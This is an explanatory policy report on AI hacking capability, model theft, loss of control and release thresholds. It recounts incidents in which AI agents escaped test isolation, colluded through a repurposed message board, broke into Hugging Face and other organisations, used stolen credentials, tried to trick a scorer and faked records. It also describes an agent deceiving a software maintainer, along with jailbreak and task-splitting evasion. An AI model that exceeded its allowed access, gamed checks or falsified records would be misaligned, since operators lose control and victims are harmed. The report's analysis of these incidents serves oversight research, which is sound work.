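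Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (the individual numbers in the model), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief would need about six hours to copy a closed model of that size over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the copy takes about 260 days, which gives the developer much more time to notice the theft. Bug-finding helps the thief here only if it uncovers a flaw in the system that enforces the limit.

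No such limit would protect the research ideas behind a model. RAND points out that these ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they are much harder to contain. A training method could fit in an email, though a thief would still need the computing power and time to train a model with it.

### Can developers use the same tools to protect themselves?

AI developers are unusually well placed to benefit from bug-finding. They have the newest models before anyone else, can read all of their own source code, and can install a fix on their own machines the same day. Most of the delays that hurt open-source maintainers and small firms don't affect them. A developer that finds and fixes nearly all of its flaws leaves few for a thief to exploit, even if the thief has an equally good model.

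The advantage is weaker for software and equipment that developers buy, because they have to wait for the vendors' patches. It is weaker still against bribery. Having the best models also didn't prevent a failure at OpenAI in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have used those models to check the isolation first.

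On balance, the tools probably make it harder to steal from a developer that spends heavily on using them, at least through software flaws. It is uncertain whether developers will spend enough, since strict security slows their own researchers. Outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish their security levels.

### From a copied model to a biological weapon

A general-purpose model that can hack may also know a lot of biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone with a stolen or open copy could remove such safeguards.

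This route to catastrophe has several links, and the evidence gets thinner along the way:

- People can get capable models without effective safeguards. Direct tests support this, at least for hacking.
- Such a model would give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. For some 2025 models the developers couldn't rule this out, which is different from showing that it is true.
- The novice would then succeed in the laboratory, where obtaining materials and making experiments work are separate obstacles. This is mostly inference.
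- The resulting attack would kill millions. This is inference too.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the lag of 4 to 7 months may not hold for biology.

When a model's spread creates biological danger, hacking skill contributes only if somebody stole the model. If a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at both hacking and biology, the biological danger is the same as if the model couldn't hack. If an open model with equal biological skill comes out six months after a theft, preventing the theft would have delayed the danger by only six months.

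Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance that thieves steal a capable model and it reaches someone who wants a biological weapon, and a 0.1% chance that the model's help then leads to an attack that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths that year, and if better bug-finding doubled the chance of such a theft, it would add another 1,000. But nobody has measured the second probability. If it is actually 0.001%, the addition is 10 deaths, so most of the disagreement about this route is about biology rather than hacking.

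An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. This is reasonable for models that can hack, because a patched computer is safer no matter who has the model. But tighter cybersecurity does nothing about models that help with pathogens, so delaying bad actors' access by a few months may be worth more for those models.

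### Would fear of theft make states race?

A government that expects a rival to steal its best models may build and use them faster, before it loses its lead. It may also fear that the rival will sabotage its models, or be tempted to sabotage the rival's. Nevo lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage as threats to American AI systems. If this competition led governments to cut safety testing or hand more military decisions to AI, it could contribute to the kind of war discussed in the previous section.

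Governments already treat the best models as strategic assets. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that this created an opening for Chinese competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge, since no foreign government can switch those off.

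These events show that concern about hacking can lead a state to restrict access, and that restrictions can increase demand for open models. They don't show that fear of theft has made any government speed up AI development. That fear could instead slow a government down, because a lead is worth less if a rival can copy it within weeks, and the government might then secure its data centers before paying for the next model.

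## What does hacking skill add to the risk of losing control of AI systems?

An AI model that can break into computers for a criminal may also break into them when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic and AISI soon found smaller incidents in their own tests. Hacking skill made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents did something OpenAI never intended or why OpenAI took so long to notice. Most of the disagreement about loss of control is about those two questions.

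### The argument step by step

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intent and people can't readily stop or correct them. For hacking to lead to a catastrophe of this kind, three premises must all hold:

- An AI system pursues something that its operators did not intend.
- It can break into systems that they did not give it.
- People can't stop it in time.

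Hacking skill directly supplies only the second premise. If a model is skilled at hacking but attacks only what its operators choose, the danger comes from the operators. A model with a harmful aim and no hacking skill can use only the access people give it, though that may still be a lot, since companies give AI agents passwords, email accounts and cloud computers.

Suppose companies run a million long agent tasks a year. In one task in 1,000 the agent pursues something unintended, in 10% of those cases it manages to break into an outside system, and in 1% of those break-ins people fail to stop it before it does serious harm. That makes one serious case a year (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01). If better bug-finding raises the 10% to 80%, there are eight cases. If faster detection then cuts the 1% to 0.1%, the number falls to 0.8. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that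 hacking skill can multiply the risk only up to a point, which here is tenfold because the 10% can't rise above 100%.

The premises also affect one another. A system that has broken into many machines is harder to stop.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the public model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. In ExploitGym, a model must use a particular flaw to reach a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how well the agents could hack. It meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

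Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the string. OpenAI later reported that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning as they worked. About 1,200 agents had found one another through an internal service for downloading software, which they turned into a message board. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models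 and data.

The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's own report emphasizes stealing solutions more. The two motives are hard to separate, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

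The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret strings and could have submitted them for a perfect score. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each string, a check OpenAI had not included.

The unintended aim was therefore narrow, and neither investigation describes the agents as seeking power or trying to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part for that reason. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials.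 As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. An operator who expects each agent to pursue only its own score could miss this cooperation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the cooperation generalized from that training.

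The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The known damage is far below California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

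The investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, and the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze most of it. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have if it had lied.

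### Why didn't OpenAI stop them sooner?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warnings for weeks. Agents first left messages for one another during training in May, and around May 26 an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the same software service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

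Once agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI began to suspect its own models on July 20, nine days after the break-in started, and only because agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's systems and set off an alert.

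This is evidence for the third premise, because the people responsible for the agents didn't stop the attack and the victim's defenders had to. But OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. The agents had broken into other companies' computers, but the model still ran on OpenAI's.

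An AI system would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to hardware that its developer didn't control. To do this, it would have to get its own weights out, find or pay for powerful computers, and keep running there unnoticed. AISI tests models on the skills this would take, and in December 2025 it reported that success rates had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. Better hacking would help with several of these steps, but a leading model's weights would still be slow to copy.

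Agents could also become harder to stop by falsifying the records people use to monitor them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the record of something they did. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But a company that relies on the same records to notice an attack could still miss one.

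### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model broke into one of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

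In every case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, the internet was available. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning recognized that the system was real, but it carried on.
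- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to do what its developer wants). That seems mostly right. The models carried out the break-in Anthropic asked for, but on the wrong computers. The four runs with Opus 4.7 fit this description less well, because we would expect a human tester who realized that the company was real to stop and ask.

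These incidents also required much less hacking skill than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes. The second premise was probably true for badly protected targets well before 2026.

### AISI's incident and its later simulation

AISI had its own incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what the models could do. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), says that from July 25 to 28 agents directed "sustained, unsanctioned activity" at real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

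AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions came from runs of Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called the sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

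AISI listed five possible contributing factors. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some safeguards were off and that AISI had not told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet. That left a lot to the agents' judgment, though most people wouldn't need to be told not to deceive a stranger.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found breaches in 0.004% of its runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI gave every agent open internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a huge and varied set of tests. AISI also noticed the unsanctioned actions through ordinary network monitoring while its tests were still running, which suggests that basic precautions can weaken the third premise considerably.

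In September AISI published results from a fully simulated test in which nothing could reach a real victim. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that AISI ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

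Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but hacking skill alone could explain the difference, because the rate counts only attacks that succeeded. If both models made an attempt in 30% of runs, for example, Astra would have succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. Counting failed attempts as well would show whether Astra was also more willing to attack. The explanation matters less to victims, since a more skilled model does more harm than an equally willing but less skilled one.

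### Early loss of control, or badly run tests?

Whether any of these incidents was a loss of control depends partly on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collected definitions and found no consensus. The definition in a bill by US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators," which clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face. A 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of experts counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the attack.

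Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. All the incidents of July 2026 would be deviations. People disagree about whether they are small versions of the other two.

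One side sees early cases of loss of control. Its best evidence is OpenAI's reported finding that the research model's behavior developed during training. Training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, which made them more likely to do so again, and both behaviors became more common as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents also rose sharply. If ordinary training can produce these behaviors by accident, fixing one test won't remove them.

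The other view is that these were badly configured tests with the safeguards off. Anthropic gave its models false information about where they were. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets to keep trying, and messages from other agents urging them on. OpenAI calls this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." It also found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. Both companies say their normal safeguards would have caught or blocked most of what happened.

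The two views predict different things:

| Situation | If these are early cases of loss of control | If these were badly run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developers secure their test environments | Agents find other ways out | Incidents become rare |
| Customers use agents with safeguards on | Some incidents occur, and more as agents work for longer | Almost none occur |
| Models improve | Unauthorized attacks become more frequent and more successful | Newer models stop more often when a target is real |
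| Hacking skill grows | The harm grows with it | The harm stays small |

The evidence on the first row favors early loss of control, at least at OpenAI. After the company closed the route its agents had used, the agents found a new one within about a day of restarting. But that repair was narrow, and OpenAI has since begun rebuilding its test environments on the assumption that agents may break through any single barrier. Those defenses would be a fairer test.

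OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports the other side, if it holds outside the company's own preliminary experiments. But it may not be enough when customers run agents on a huge scale. If an agent attacks something in one out of ten long, frustrating tasks, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 1,000 attacks in a million such tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That many incidents can't be dismissed as a one-off, but nobody can calculate the rate without knowing how many tasks the agents ran.

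The evidence on newer models is mixed. Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped when it realized its target was real, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from isolated incidents. Astra's results point the other way. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognizes a simulation may attack more freely than it would in a real network, or it may behave better because it expects someone to check. Astra's 29.2% could therefore overstate or understate the rate in real use.

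Both explanations are probably partly right. Misconfigured tests explain how the agents got the opportunity, and training explains much of what OpenAI's agents did with it. The harm was limited partly because the agents' aim was narrow and partly because they still depended on their developers' computers. Better hacking skill doesn't broaden an agent's aim, but it could eventually end its dependence on those computers.

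Developers can also use hacking skill to contain AI systems. After the attack, OpenAI used its own models to search its research systems for flaws and had the maker of the software service fix the flaws its agents had exploited. Such a search wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's breaches, where internet access was already open and the victims had weak passwords.

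## How do developers and governments decide when cyber capability is too dangerous to release?

Developers mostly decide for themselves when a model's hacking skill makes it too dangerous to release, and the largest have written rules for this. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to manage the risks of their best models, but leave most of the details to them. A model that crosses a threshold in a developer's rules can still be released. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after placing it at the highest level of cyber capability in its rules.

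### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to running cyberattacks on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could really use. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates:

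- With no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

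The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and objects that it requires automation, because a model could make human hackers far more productive before it automates anything. The post also says that the Critical threshold sounds extremely high. Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025. (The first version dates from December 2023.)

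In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. Google had earlier separated uplift from autonomy, and Liu and colleagues use the same distinction, testing uplift with short hacking exercises and autonomy with complete attacks. A threshold based on harm covers models that only assist human hackers, which answers the blog post's objection. But it is harder to apply because no hacking test measures expected harm, so Google needs a risk model like GovAI's to turn a test score into a decision.

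Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for its most dangerous models, had no formal threshold for hacking when version 3.0 came out in early 2026, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have added one since. Its separate framework for complying with California's law does cover cyberattacks. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public was therefore a separate judgment. Anthropic later released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking. It ended up doing much the same thing as the company with two cyber thresholds, selling a restricted model to the public and giving the full version to selected defenders.

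### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law sets a level of cyber capability above which a release is illegal. A company can break the law by ignoring its own framework, but it has a lot of freedom to decide what the framework requires.

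The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It names cyber offense as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI uses the same four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. The code goes further than the American laws because companies that sign it promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, although each company makes that judgment itself, using risk levels that it defined.

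Governments can also override a developer's release decision. The clearest case so far is the US export-control order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide. The order covered Fable despite its safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign customers had no contractual remedy.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI tightened its controls even though it had not shown that the model was Critical. It isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard.

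OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator access, but only if the system had detected it.

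On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra wrote an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a malicious file. It also combined several operating system flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

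These results are impressive, but neither attack is an elite exploit as Halstead and Righetti define it. The browser attack requires someone to open the file, and the other requires an attacker who already has access to the system. The published examples come from only one browser and one operating system, while the definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published, but if it doesn't, it interpreted its threshold cautiously.

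The case for releasing Astra depended on its safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would get at least one answer 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A real attack usually takes many answered requests, which gives these programs more chances to detect it.

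OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without permission. It gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulation, published later that month, an early version of Astra completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs. The tests used different situations and perhaps different versions of the model, but Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's test clearly didn't mean it would stay within its task everywhere.

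OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and promoted its ability to use a computer as a person would (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to extend them later to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

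OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests it relied on, and judged its own safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also sees sales of defensive security services as a critical source of revenue. That gives the company a reason to release a strong hacking model and to advertise how strong it is. Outside testers could warn OpenAI, but none of the laws described above required it to get their approval.

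### What happened after the release

On September 20 a research model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

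OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out the new process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches the public. The model has no live internet access during training, and OpenAI tests the training environment by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI promised in August to add such safeguards to its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version yet.

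The delay of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence for thresholds, since OpenAI made its biggest changes only after its agents had attacked another company. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was at the High level, where the main requirement applies before release, and the attack happened during a test. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies use and contain their models.

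### Three ways to release a model

In a GovAI survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents what a developer should do with a model that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, and gave them three options.

| Option | What the public gets | What selected defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The full model, with no safeguards | The same model |
| Closed model with safeguards | Access through the developer's service, with hacking requests refused | The same restricted access |
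| Early access for defenders | Restricted access for four months, then open weights | The full model from the start |

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative to immediate open release would lower the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. Respondents disagreed a lot about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which option was best. Only 21 people answered this part of the survey, all in mid-2025.

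Respondents thought that a closed model's safeguards would mainly stop amateurs and individual professional hackers. More capable groups could get around the safeguards, or steal the weights and sell exploits to others. Some also pointed out that a developer can't easily tell an attacker from a security researcher, because both ask for the same things.

For the survey's closed option, respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best ones of August 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. By 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was meaningfully better. If a closed model refuses to help a hacker, they can now switch to a good open one, so the benefit of closed models is probably smaller than the respondents estimated.

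Many respondents doubted that four months of early access was long enough. Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 30 and the vendor takes two weeks to fix it, which is the average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. Users then have 76 days to install the patch before the weights become public on about day 120. If defenders find the flaw on day 100, users have six days.

Many industrial operators would miss both deadlines. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% installed patches at least monthly, and in most industries they did so quarterly or less often. About half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about half worried about downtime. But Aspen Digital cites data showing that when attackers do exploit a flaw, they first do so less than a day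 after its disclosure, on average.

Selected defenders got Mythos Preview less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so something close to the early-access option has already happened, though nobody planned it. No $10 billion worm is known to have followed. That is weak evidence about the survey's scenario, because nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 lets ordinary hackers write elite exploits.

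### Is 6 to 12 months the right horizon?

A developer that sets a threshold must also decide how far ahead to count the harm. In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti argue that for misuse it makes most sense to count expected harm over about 6 to 12 months, because after that attackers could get similar help elsewhere and the developer's decision would no longer make much difference.

If a release adds d dollars of damage a year, and attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere after L years, the release is responsible for d × L dollars of damage. GovAI estimated $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the elite-exploit scenario. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so the release would be responsible for about $330 million to $5.8 billion in damage.

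One reason Halstead and Righetti give for the horizon is that open-weight models were about six months behind the best models when they wrote, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. AISI's 2026 measurements support this, and IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Just Security likewise argues that restricting Mythos "only buys time."

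The other reason is that many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, usually 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. A developer can therefore eventually match a regulated model while staying below the limit, and how soon depends on how far above the limit the original model was. If the original used three times the limit, an equivalent model would fall below it after about 7 to 19 months. If it used ten times the limit, this would take from 15 months to more than three years. This argument supports a one-year horizon only for models fairly close to the limit.

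Counting damage over too short a period can make withholding a model look more useful than it is. Suppose a new hacking ability causes $2 billion in damage in the first six months after attackers get it, and none later because defenders have caught up. If a company releases the model in January, the damage occurs between January and June. If the company withholds it and an open model with the same ability appears in July, the damage occurs between July and December. Counting only the damage from January to June makes it look as if withholding the model prevented $2 billion in damage, when it only delayed it. Withholding reduces the total only if defenders use the extra time. If early access lets them fix enough flaws to halve the damage, it saves $1 billion. This is a good reason to give defenders early access while restricting public access.

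A short horizon also causes trouble when every developer uses it. If five companies will have equally capable models ready one month apart, each of the first four can say that its release matters for only a month, because the next company will release its model anyway. All of them may release, although they could have prevented much more harm by waiting together. A government shouldn't use the same horizon, because it can influence what all the companies do, and perhaps whether anyone publishes open weights.

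Some effects of a release also last longer than a year. Attackers can keep the passwords and exploits they collect in the first six months, and other developers can catch up sooner by training their models on the released model's answers. Halstead and Righetti limit their argument to misuse, so it doesn't cover a model that acts without authorization. For a single company deciding about misuse, a period of 6 to 12 months seems roughly right, provided the company also counts harm that begins in that period and continues after it.

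### Should defenders build AI that attacks?

If safeguards only delay attackers, defenders may need AI models that can hack too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, by Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues, argues for this on the grounds that AI agents remove the shortage of skilled hackers that has protected most targets. It adds that each attempt costs so little that attackers can profit even if most attempts fail.

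Zhuo and colleagues find a weakness in each of the usual safeguards. Developers can remove exploit code from the training data, but a model that reasons well about software can work out new attacks. They can train the model to refuse forbidden tasks, but an attacker can split a task into steps that look harmless. They can limit who uses the model, but those limits stop working once someone steals the weights or builds an equivalent model.

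They conclude that defenders should first learn to attack, much as companies already hire people to break into their networks. They want tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained to find flaws in real software instead of following a fixed procedure. They would allow the attacking agents to run only in audited simulations and use what those agents learn to train other agents that only defend.

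Maintainers have more vulnerability reports than they can handle. A working exploit shows that a flaw is dangerous, so they know to fix it first. Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public, and a long list of possible bugs doesn't show which ones those will be.

The weak point in Zhuo and colleagues' proposal is the simulation. Five months after they published it, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that the company thought was isolated and attacked Hugging Face. An attacking model would also be a valuable target for theft. And it may be impossible to train an agent that only defends, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is also the first step in an attack. These are reasons for strict containment, but they are weak reasons for defenders to go without such models, since hacking skill seems to come with general AI progress anyway.

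### Who gets access?

Any early-access program has to exclude most people. The survey's version included only Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters, leaving out hospitals, power companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

People outside the program still benefit when it covers software they use. A hospital in Kenya that runs Windows gets the same patches as one in Ohio. But the Kenyan hospital gets no such help with a records system written by a local company that has no access. Geer suspected that much of the code a country depends on is unique to it. Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws than Chinese firms, which is consistent with this concern. The Chinese firms' customers may be running software with flaws that a similar search would have found, and attackers with an equally good model could find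 them first.

Woodward and Rogoyski object that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense, but companies and governments in two countries control that access and can withdraw it within days, as the June order showed. They recommend that other countries negotiate guaranteed access, share computing resources with their neighbors, and keep improving basic security. Improving basic security may matter most for now, since, by their account, most successful break-ins still exploit simple failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

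Developers have a reason to keep the list short, because each additional user could be a source of leaks or an attacker with a false identity. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes that a developer first assess what a model could do for attackers and defenders, then set specific goals for who should get it. Defenders would have priority even under the tightest restrictions. A developer could also help people it doesn't trust with the model by scanning their software and sending them the results. This is fairly easy for open-source projects because the code is already public. A foreign company would have to hand over its private code and trust the developer and the developer's government not to keep the flaws secret for their own use.

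## How should security harms today be weighed against longer-term risks?

Expected losses alone can't settle how to divide money and time between preventing ordinary break-ins now and preventing a far larger disaster that may never come. The answer depends mostly on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Much of the work that stops ordinary attacks also makes a disaster less likely, so the two goals often compete less than they seem to, though the exceptions depend on what is being decided.

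### Three separate decisions

People argue about "near-term" and "long-term" AI risk as if there were a single decision to make. AI-driven bug-finding raises at least three.

A company that can find thousands of flaws has to decide how fast to look for them and how soon to tell anyone. Most of what is at stake falls within a year or two, and the main conflict is between the interests of people who patch quickly and those who don't.

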